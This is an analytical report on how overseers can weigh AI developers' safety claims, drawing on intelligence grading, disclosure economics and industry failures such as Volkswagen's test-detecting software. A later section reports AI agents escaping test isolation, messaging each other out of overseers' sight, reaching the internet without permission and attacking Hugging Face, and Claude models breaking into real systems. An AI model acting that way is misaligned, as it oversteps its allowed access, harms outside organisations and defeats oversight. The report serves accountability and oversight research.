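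These distinctions suit safety documents well. A new testing laboratory would get an F, which isn't a criticism, and its finding could still get a 1 if another source independently confirmed it. A developer with a good record could get a B while its claim gets a 6, because only its own staff have seen the model. However, the code doesn't protect against false corroboration. An analyst who believed that Curveball and the other three sources were independent could have given the report of mobile laboratories a 1 in good faith.

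People find it hard to grade a source's reliability separately from the truth of its information. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) review research going back to the 1960s in which officers mostly chose matching grades, such as A1, B2 and C3. People may use the source's reliability as a cue to whether the information is true. If so, an overseer who reads both grades counts the source's reputation twice.

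People who receive the grades have trouble too. Kelly and colleagues describe a 1975 study by Samet in which US army captains were given reports with different grades and judged which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. The captains also separately put a probability on each grade. In a third of the cases, their two sets of answers conflicted or the probabilities were tied.

In their own experiments, Kelly and colleagues asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts to rate pieces of information using only two grades, one for the source and one for the information itself. Both grades raised the ratings by similar amounts. When the grades conflicted, the wording of the question affected which grade the analysts gave more weight. They rated an E1 report (bad source, confirmed information) as more likely to be accurate than an A5 report (excellent source, improbable information),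 though two milder conflicts showed no significant difference. But when asked how trustworthy the information was, they rated the report from the better source higher in all three comparisons. A group of 175 non-experts answered in much the same way.

An earlier experiment suggested that people are less consistent from one occasion to the next when the two grades conflict. Kelly and colleagues found that this result depended on how the researchers scored the errors, and they regard the question as open. Participants in the new experiments saw only letters and numbers, not actual reports, so the results are a rough guide to what an analyst would do with a real file.

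An overseer could reduce the overlap by having one person grade the laboratory and another grade the finding without seeing the laboratory's name. But the grades are not probabilities, and the code has no rule for combining three B2 reports. To combine them, the overseer needs likelihood ratios and some idea of how much the reports repeat each other.

### Reading silence

An auditor learns little from the silence of a company's customer, but can learn more from a developer's silence about its own model, because the developer knows which tests it ran. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made the classic argument for this in separate 1981 papers.

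In a simple model, companies receive safety grades from 1 to 5, each equally common. They can't lie about their grade but can keep it secret. Readers at first assume that a silent company is average, a 3, so companies with a 4 or a 5 gain by publishing. That leaves the 1s, 2s and 3s silent, with an average of 2, so the 3s gain by publishing too. The average then falls to 1.5, and the 2s publish as well. In the end only the 1s stay silent, and readers can infer that any silent company has the worst grade.

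The argument holds only if publishing has no downside of its own, the company has the result, and readers know that it does. AI developers often don't meet these conditions. A developer may not have run the test, or may have a good reason to withhold the result. Readers must also be suspicious enough to infer that a withheld result is bad.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this last condition with a simple game in which senders held private information and receivers acted on what the senders disclosed. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough about what they hadn't been told, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and those who expected more trust withheld more. The economics website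 VoxEU concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

Later experiments in *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty* (Koch, Penczynski and Zhang, 2025) complicate the result. Buyers were unsure how much checkable information the seller had to choose from, yet they adjusted quite well and, if anything, became more suspicious. The researchers conclude that naivety may be less common when the situation prompts people to look closely. That is mildly encouraging for overseers, whose job is to look closely. But overseers may wait years to learn whether a safety claim was true, or never find out, which makes their position similar to that of the players without feedback.

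Selective publication is a subtler form of silence. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman chose which chart to show. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2024), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, studied such choices in the laboratory and found that some receivers did not fully account for the sender's selection of what they saw.

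This mistake can make weak evidence look strong. In the earlier example, a broken safeguard passes the test with probability 0.2. Suppose a developer commissions ten separate tests of this kind and publishes one pass. An overseer who thinks there was only one test will use a ratio of 4.5. But a broken safeguard has an 89% chance of passing at least one of the ten, so if the developer would have published any pass it got, the ratio is only about 1.1. An overseer therefore needs to know how many tests the developer ran, including any it abandoned.

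### Why admissions weigh more than reassurances

In the first example, the developer vouched for its safeguard with probability 0.95 if it worked and 0.60 if it didn't. That leaves 0.05 and 0.40 for everything else the developer might do. Suppose they divide as follows (again with invented numbers):

| What the developer does | Probability if the safeguard works | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Overseer moves from 50% to |
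|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vouches for it | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 61% |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 17% |
| Admits that it fails | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 5% |

The reassurance is weak evidence because the developer would usually give it whether or not the safeguard worked. The admission is strong evidence because a developer with a working safeguard has almost no reason to make it, though it could do so by mistake. Silence falls between the two, and its weight depends heavily on what developers normally disclose. If most developers never discussed such safeguards, working or not, the ratio for silence would be close to 1. If the law requires publication, an omission is much stronger evidence of a problem. For example, leaving out the summary of catastrophic-risk assessments that California requires with each new model would give an overseer far more cause for suspicion than leaving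 out a hallucination rate.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer admits that its model helped novices with a weapon but an outside laboratory finds no such danger. An overseer might start at even odds that the model is harmless, meaning that it gives no significant help. The developer's admission has a ratio of 0.05, as in the table. A laboratory with little time might find nothing with probability 0.95 if the model is harmless and 0.5 if it isn't, a ratio of 1.9. Together they leave a probability of about 9% that the model is harmless. The laboratory is more independent, but its result counts for less because it was quite likely in either case.

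Not every admission goes against the developer's interests. A company that describes its model as dangerously good at hacking is also advertising it, so that claim deserves less weight than an admission that a safeguard failed. A developer may also disclose a fault because a journalist or regulator was about to. The disclosure is still good evidence of the fault, but poor evidence that the developer is candid.

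A developer's record of volunteering bad news should make its reassurances more credible. OpenAI's admission that one version of GPT-5 had got worse at following its instruction hierarchy adds a little to such a record. If a developer's record suggested that it would vouch for a broken safeguard with probability 0.30 instead of 0.60, its word alone would leave the overseer 76% confident that the safeguard works, rather than 61%. But the overseer should be careful about assuming that a developer who admits minor faults would also admit major ones, because it has much more to lose by admitting those.

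### Where the numbers could come from

A laboratory's miss rate is the easiest number to measure. Someone with access to the model can make copies with broken safeguards, mix them with sound ones, and count how many of the broken copies the laboratory passes when it isn't told which are which. This needs the developer's help and a fair number of copies. If a laboratory misses 2 broken safeguards out of 10, its estimated miss rate is 20%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. The ratio for a pass could then be anywhere from 1.6 to 36. If it misses 20 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 13% and 29%, and the ratio lies between about 3 and 7. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, in which case the test would underestimate the laboratory's miss rate.

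An overseer could estimate how often a developer vouches for safeguards that don't work by collecting cases in which a safeguard turned out to be broken and counting how often the developer had previously said it was sound. The count will probably be too low because it leaves out faults that nobody has discovered, and developers will have vouched for most of those. Any one company may also have only a few cases, so the overseer might have to pool several developers even though they differ.

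Often the overseer can only guess at these probabilities, and a range then reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure. Suppose the probability that the developer would vouch for a broken safeguard is between 0.3 and 0.9, and the laboratory's miss rate is between 0.1 and 0.4. Starting from even odds, an overseer who receives a reassurance and a passed test should be 70% to 97% confident that the safeguard works. If the test fails instead, that confidence should be 10% to 35%, so the safeguard is more likely broken than not under every combination of guesses.

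Whether the width of a range matters depends on the decision. An overseer who needs to be 60% sure can accept the passed test without refining any of the guesses, but one who needs to be 90% sure can't, and should find out which guess affects the result more. If the other numbers stay as they were in the original example, varying the laboratory's miss rate moves the result between 78% and 93%, while varying the developer's figure moves it between 83% and 93%. The miss rate is therefore better to investigate, and it is also easier to measure.

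The overseer should write down its guesses about the laboratory's reliability before the test result arrives. An overseer who dislikes the result can too easily decide afterwards that the laboratory was never much good. Analysts who believed Curveball made a similar move when they decided that a wall contradicting his account might be fake.

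## What happened when other industries were trusted to report on themselves?

Regulators and auditors in other industries have often relied on evidence from the companies they were checking. Three especially well-documented failures involved Volkswagen's diesel cars, the bank balances of the payments company Wirecard, and the cladding on Grenfell Tower in London. In each case, the people relying on the paperwork accepted it for years.

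### Volkswagen's laboratory results

To sell a new car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and for California a second one from the California Air Resources Board (CARB). The written application includes emissions test results and a description of every device that alters how the emission controls work. Volkswagen's applications for its diesel cars included a signed statement that they "have been tested in accordance with good engineering practice". Volkswagen later pleaded guilty and acknowledged, in a statement of facts agreed with the US Department of Justice, that both regulators had certified the cars based on what its employees told them.

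From the 2009 models onwards, Volkswagen's cars passed the laboratory emissions test because their software recognised it. A car being tested stands on rollers and follows a published sequence of speeds. When the software detected that sequence, it ran the emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases. In 2013 a supervisor approved an improvement that also monitored the steering wheel, which isn't turned during the test. The EPA's routine checks on cars already in use found nothing wrong. Repeating the laboratory test on thousands more cars wouldn't have exposed the cheating, because the software would have recognised the test every time.

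The West Virginia University team that exposed the problem was hired to help show that diesel cars could have low emissions, not to look for fraud. According to team member Thiruvengadam (2019), a nonprofit research group called the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) wanted to make this case to European legislators and thought that the American versions of the cars would demonstrate it. The award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who were also on the team.

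*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment and driven over five routes in California. Two were Volkswagens that had met the limit for nitrogen oxides on rollers at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car met the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on hilly rural roads. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* gives a slightly higher maximum for the affected cars, 40 times the limit.

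Several innocent explanations didn't fit these results. The researchers had scanned the cars for malfunctions and found none. They started the road tests with warm engines, which usually pollute less than cold ones. The third car's results made it unlikely that the equipment gave high readings for every diesel. Thompson and colleagues could not yet explain the large discrepancy. Three cars are also a small sample, and they limited their conclusions to those three.

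The regulators took almost 16 months after the final report in May 2014 to get an explanation from Volkswagen. CARB asked increasingly specific questions and ran more tests. Volkswagen's employees blamed driving patterns and technical faults, and offered repairs. They told customers that a 2014 software update would improve the cars, but it also made the software better at recognising tests. The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee ignored his instructions and told CARB that some cars controlled their emissions differently in laboratory tests than on the road. On 3 September a supervisor admitted the deception, which had lasted about six years. The software was in about 585,000 cars sold in the United States, and Volkswagen agreed to pay the penalties listed in the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3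 Billion*.

Even during the investigation, CARB accepted the company's word about another engine. In January 2015 it refused to certify the 2016 cars with a larger, 3.0-litre diesel until Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi confirmed that they didn't have the same problem. Audi's employees did so on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. That November, Audi admitted that these cars also had software that cut back the emission controls on the road. By the auditors' rule on conflicting evidence, CARB should have measured the larger cars on the road before approving them.

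### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

For years, the accounting firm EY approved Wirecard's accounts, which showed large sums of cash supposedly held for the company in banks in Asia. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for three of those years EY had not checked directly with the Singapore bank where much of the money was meant to be. EY had instead relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee who supposedly looked after the bank accounts, which the rules on external confirmation are meant to prevent.

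By 2020 the money was supposed to be at two large banks in the Philippines, BDO Unibank and Bank of the Philippine Islands. Both denied having any business relationship with Wirecard, according to BusinessWorld's *Wirecard's $2.1B did not enter PHL*. They did so on Friday 19 June, the day Wirecard's chief executive resigned, in the week that the public learned that €1.9 billion was missing. An overseer can give these denials a lot of weight, because although a bank might have an embarrassing reason to disown a client, it could hardly hope to get away with denying that it held €1.9 billion of deposits while the client was trying to find them.

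The central bank provided a further check two days later, when it initially found that none of the money had entered the country (Villanueva, 2020, *Probe shows no Wirecard funds in PH banks*). This was useful because the two banks' client lists couldn't settle whether money had crossed the border. The central bank's governor also said that both banks "state" that Wirecard was not a client (ABS-CBN, *German firm's missing money did not enter Philippines*), but this only repeated the banks' own denials. The head of the secretariat of the country's Anti-Money Laundering Council later told Wright, in *Wirecard*, that the governor's statement still held, but this confirmation was not fully independent because the governor also chaired the council.

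The banks said rogue employees had falsified documents indicating that some of Wirecard's money was there, according to BloombergQuint's *No Missing Wirecard Funds in Philippines, Central Bank Says*. If so, a document from a real employee of a real bank could still be false. Anyone seeking confirmation therefore has to write to the part of the bank that keeps the records, not to the employee who signed the earlier letter.

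The false balances went undetected for years because the auditor had not asked the banks about them directly, which would have taken little effort. Once someone did ask, the banks answered within days.

### Fire tests on Grenfell's cladding

In June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. The main fuel was the new cladding, thin aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The manufacturer, Arconic, sold the panels as Reynobond 55 PE. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private body that assesses building products, had issued a certificate for them in 2008.

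Builders could rivet the panels flat to the wall or hang them from rails as shallow folded boxes called cassettes. Cassettes, which were used on Grenfell Tower, performed far worse in fires. Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower’s cladding system were tested* reports that Arconic did not tell the BBA about a drastic failure in a fire test of the cassette version, although its contract required it to share all its test data. The BBA's certificate included a diagram covering both versions. Arconic's president, Claude Schmidt, later accepted that this was a "misleading half truth".

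Arconic got more bad results in later tests. The cassette failed again in 2011, and in November 2013 the riveted panel got a C and the cassette an E on the European scale of fire performance, which runs from A (best) to F. Meanwhile, Arconic sold hundreds of thousands of square metres of the product in the UK.

People choosing cladding relied on the BBA, which had seen only the test results that Arconic gave it. They therefore had one source on the fire risk of cassettes, though they may well have thought they had two, the manufacturer and an independent certifier. A developer that commissions ten tests and publishes one pass creates the same problem, but Arconic's omission also misled an expert whose job was to check.

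Arconic also sold a different form of the product from the one laboratories had tested. It supplied flat sheets, which other firms cut and shaped into panels, but the tests and the BBA certificate covered only the finished panels. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found no evidence that anyone had tested the sheets, as they left the factory, against British or European fire standards. An overseer who reads "certified" in a sales brochure therefore has to find out which form of the product the certificate covers.

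Nobody outside the company put all this together until after the fire. The public inquiry, which could compel witnesses and documents, published its final report in September 2024, seven years after the fire and more than sixteen years after the BBA issued the certificate. Cheap outside checks exposed the falsehoods about Volkswagen's cars and Wirecard's balances. The equivalent for Arconic's cassettes would have been for the BBA to ask the test laboratory for a list of every test it had run on the product.

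### How companies influenced the evidence

These companies influenced the evidence in three ways, and an overseer needs a different check for each.

| What the company did | Examples | A check that avoids the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the test, or knew exactly what it would be | Volkswagen wrote software to recognise the published test, and Arconic chose which fire tests to show the BBA | Test under conditions the company can't predict, and get a complete list of tests from the laboratory |
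| Carried the message | EY relied on papers from Wirecard and its trustee, and the BBA got its fire results from Arconic | Ask the bank or laboratory directly |
| Paid the checker | Wirecard paid EY, and Arconic was the BBA's client | Have someone else choose and pay the checker |

All three problems can arise with AI developers, whose models may recognise a test even if nobody designed them to. The problems can also occur together, as they did with Arconic, so solving one may leave the others in place. For example, a letter sent directly by a laboratory is of limited use if the developer told the laboratory what to test. A regulator's checks may not be independent either, since some of the people who checked the Boeing 737 MAX on the American regulator's behalf were Boeing employees.

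The evidence that payment did harm is the weakest of the three. Companies choose and pay nearly all financial auditors, and most audited accounts are not frauds on Wirecard's scale. EY might have made the same mistake if a regulator had paid its fees. To find out whether payment matters, researchers would need to change who pays the auditors for some companies but not others, then compare both groups' reports with the truth.

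### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the factory's air and waste water, and sent a report to the state pollution regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee.

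The audit system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. Yet auditors, factories and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors had presumably not taken all the measurements they reported.

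The study covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
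- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

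Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to factories under the old rules, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with repeat readings in both groups. Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The pattern was especially clear for suspended particles, an air pollutant. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Auditors apparently preferred figures that would pass without looking too good, as they put 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the repeat readings put only 19% there.

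Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when it worked under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from attracting more honest firms. Auditors' reports depended heavily on who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work.

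These results also show how informative a passing report was. In the group under the old rules, 55.7% of the repeat readings were within the limit. If auditors never reported a clean reading as too high, they passed about 65% of the readings that really were too high (28.8 of the remaining 44.3 percentage points). A passing report then had a likelihood ratio of about 1/0.65, or 1.5, close to the 1.58 in the made-up example of a developer vouching for its safeguard. A pass from a certified outside auditor whom the factory chose and paid was therefore roughly as strong evidence for the regulator as a company's own reassurance. Under the new rules, by the same calculation, auditors passed about 14% of the high readings, which gives a ratio of about 7. Auditors must have failed some clean readings by honest mistake, so the true ratios were probably a little lower.

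More honest reports also made some factories cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings usually vary) lower among factories under the new rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the result, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine, including the factories' records of violations.

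The new rules did not significantly increase the share of readings within the limit, which rose by only 2.7 percentage points. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution, but most not by enough to comply. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punished violations. It warned of closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit. Accurate reports therefore gave the dirtiest factories a reason to cut pollution, but gave factories slightly over the limit little reason to cut it further.

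The experiment can't show which of the four changes caused the effect, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Randomly assigned auditors might have taken the fee and made up the readings if nobody repeated their checks, and without random assignment, auditors would still have competed for a reputation for leniency even if their checks were repeated. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the staff doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

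Brundage and colleagues want similar protections for AI. They recommend standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people moving between developers and audit firms, and urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Gujarat's random assignment would be harder to copy. The state had dozens of certified audit firms using the same procedures to measure the same pollutants, while only a few organisations can test the most capable AI models, and they use different methods. Repeat checks may be easier to adopt, with a second laboratory rerunning a random fifth of the first one's tests and a regulator paying both. But repeat readings worked well in Gujarat partly because the colleges were at least as experienced as the auditors. A second laboratory that is worse at drawing out what a model can do would be a poor check on the first.

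### When self-reporting works

Brundage and colleagues cite the record of other industries as a reason to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", but famous failures are a biased sample of that record. Volkswagen, Wirecard and Arconic are well known because their deceptions were large and somebody uncovered them. The sample leaves out undiscovered deceptions and most honest reports, which rarely make the news. We can therefore use the three cases to understand how false evidence gets past an overseer, but not to estimate how often this happens.

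The Gujarat study is better on this point because the researchers chose factories without waiting for a scandal. Even there, more than half the repeat readings under the old rules were within the limit, so most of the auditors' reports of compliance were true. The 29% figure doesn't transfer to other industries. Participants in the audit market themselves described it as unusually bad. Also, when choosing comparison factories for the repeat visits, the researchers gave priority to those whose auditors also worked under the new rules, so the selection was not entirely random.

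Some evidence on self-reporting is more encouraging. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short studied American companies that voluntarily reported their own environmental violations to the EPA. The agency's Audit Policy reduces or waives penalties for companies that find a violation themselves, report it promptly and fix it. They found that regulators treated these reports as a sign that a company was policing itself well, and moved some of their enforcement effort elsewhere. The companies that reported went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seems to have been justified. Since companies chose whether to report, some may have been improving anyway, but the reports would still help a regulator decide whom to inspect.

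These companies were admitting faults, which makes their reports stronger evidence than the reassurances from Volkswagen and Arconic. They also knew that the EPA could inspect them and punish them for anything they left out. AI developers that disclose their own failures might deserve similar leniency, but an overseer would first need a way to find the failures they don't disclose. Otherwise a developer could report a few small problems, get a lighter inspection and keep quiet about the serious ones.

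Missing reports were also a problem in Gujarat. Roughly 30% of the factories in the study filed no audit report in a given year, though the law required one. Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old rules, especially dirty factories were among those that didn't file. Some non-filers had an innocent reason, such as having closed or changed what they made. But a regulator who read only the filed reports would have underestimated the pollution, even if every report was honest.

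## Where have AI developers' own documents been wrong or incomplete?

Developers and outsiders have found a fair number of faults in what AI companies wrote about their models and tests. Some statements were false when the developer made them, while others were true of a different version of the model or had stopped being true. Some documents left out information readers needed. At least one serious accusation remains unproved. None of the best-documented cases includes an admission of deceit like Volkswagen's, and no court has ruled on any of them.

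### "No internet access"

In 2026 Anthropic tested its Claude models' hacking skills by having them retrieve a hidden piece of data from another machine. Claude was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. In some tests it did have access, and models broke into three organisations' real systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company and its testing partner Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup, and neither knew the connection was open.

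Nobody noticed the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April, until Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs, had found the incidents by the next day, and published its account on 30 July. When it contacted the organisations, the two it could reach had not detected anything.

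The July account was also wrong, because Anthropic's search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. If Rep. Casar's office had asked in early August whether there were only three incidents, an Anthropic employee could have honestly given the wrong answer.

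Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. It inferred this mostly from what Claude had written in its reasoning. Researchers later reran the most worrying case from various points, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

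Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead. It gained nothing from the faulty setup, and it published both corrections itself. It blamed the weak July analysis on wanting to disclose the incidents quickly, which is plausible for a report written in a week. But both errors made the company look better than the facts did, so an overseer should treat a developer's first count and first explanation as provisional. The basic admission, that Claude had broken into three organisations, remained accurate.

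Anthropic has since changed its advice on how to write these prompts. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the machine and left it with internet access, which would make the description false.

### OpenAI's isolated agents

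On 21 July, in its first account of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its tests "run in a highly isolated environment". It gave a much fuller history on 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a separate technical report. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been leaving each other messages since 12 May, and by 26 May some had also reached the internet without permission. The isolation had therefore been failing for about two months when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

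METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms that the isolation failed. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

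Several people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem earlier, as the dates given by OpenAI in its technical report show.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn of the board's existence |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents using a message board during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the test |
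| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI did not yet connect the attack with its own tests |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert flagged suspicious activity on its own systems | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and told the public on 21 July |

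In June, OpenAI's leaders could have sincerely told an overseer that the agents were isolated, but the logs would have shown that they were not.

The motive given in the first account was also questionable. OpenAI wrote that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to find out how the automatic scorer worked. METR's conclusion about motive is less certain than its finding that the agents communicated, because it had to rely heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes to read the transcripts. In its August account, OpenAI still called looking up solutions a primary driver, but added that most agents already had the answer they needed and kept going because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got it.

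It is also unclear who alerted whom. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and its technical report describes OpenAI contacting Hugging Face on 20 July. But the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. An overseer could probably settle this by getting the dated messages from both companies.

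OpenAI's technical report has a section headed "Cybersecurity evaluations like ExploitGym were conducted in a secure environment". ExploitGym is the test the agents were taking. The section mostly describes, perhaps accurately, what OpenAI designed the environment to do. Many safety documents blur the distinction between how secure a system was designed to be and how secure it is, so when a developer writes that a system is isolated, an overseer should ask when someone last tried to break out of it.

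No one has shown that OpenAI's staff knew the isolation had failed when they described it as working. METR's investigation can't settle the question, because it didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier incidents in training. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

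### Scores from a different version

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, when most rival models scored around 2%. OpenAI released o3 to the public the following April. On 18 April the research group Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, reported that o3 scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

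The set of problems had changed, as well as the model. Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch AI's suggestion that OpenAI might have used an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a newer set of 290. This difference probably can't explain the whole gap. A model that solved a quarter of the older set would have solved 45 problems. If the newer set included all of those, the model would have scored about 16% even if it failed every added problem.

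The bigger reason was probably that OpenAI had released a different model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test, had scored the December version, which it now calls o3-preview, at 76%, or 88% with more computing power. It said every released version of o3 was smaller than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use, so its scores might differ. The December figure could therefore be accurate and still have misled someone deciding whether to use the model on sale in April.

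Epoch AI was not fully independent of OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the questions, and has the questions and solutions for all but 50. Here the connection makes Epoch AI's result more believable, because the lower figure was unwelcome to OpenAI, which had funded its work.

In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The announcement gave a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. That score put Meta in second place. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and users soon noticed that it behaved differently from the one they could download. The downloadable version ranked around 32nd when LMArena added it.

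Meta replied that the entry was a chat-optimised version it had experimented with, and denied a separate rumour that it had trained its models on test questions. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The announcement described the entry as an experimental chat version, which is evidence against an intention to deceive. But Meta still chose which version to show, as Milgrom's furnace salesman chose which chart to show. Meta has the weaker excuse of the two companies, because its experimental and downloadable versions existed at the same time.

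### Figures and promises that changed

Developers can also revise a document after people have started to rely on it. OpenAI changed several scores within hours of announcing its Astra model on 3 September 2026. Fortune (2026) compared saved copies of the page and found that the score for Anthropic's rival model Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% in the afternoon and was 83% the next day. The score for OpenAI's older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 83% to 80.5% and then returned to 83%.

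A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists also listed Astra's score on one reasoning test as 98.6%, a figure that later became 99.99%. OpenAI said that it always verifies results before publication and that changes between a draft and the final version are normal. That could explain why the draft differed, but not why figures changed after publication. The revisions may well have been honest corrections, and they didn't all favour OpenAI. An overseer who cites a figure from a live web page should save a dated copy.

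Developers' promises can also change. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises Anthropic for weakening its commitments to pause development when it released version 3.0 of its safety framework. The institute has campaigned for a pause, so it may judge the change more harshly than others would. But a government buyer who relied on the earlier version would be counting on a promise that Anthropic has since weakened. Anthropic made the change openly, and the older document was not false when the company published it.

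### What developers leave out of their test reports

Omissions are harder to count because someone has to decide what the developer should have included. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied a published checklist called STREAM to the reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. STREAM lists what a reader needs to know about a test of chemical or biological knowledge.

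Two of the three researchers independently scored most of the tests against each item and wrote down their reasons. All three then discussed the scores and sent them to the companies for comment. If a developer had withheld a detail for security reasons but an outside party vouched for it, the researchers counted the item as met.

Sixteen of the 23 items were partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven. For example, none gave a sample question or specified what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. None fully described the elicitation, which is the tester's effort to get the best performance from a model. Coverage of any single test was much lower. Anthropic met or partly met at most 11 of 23 items for any one test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. OpenAI met or partly met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another.

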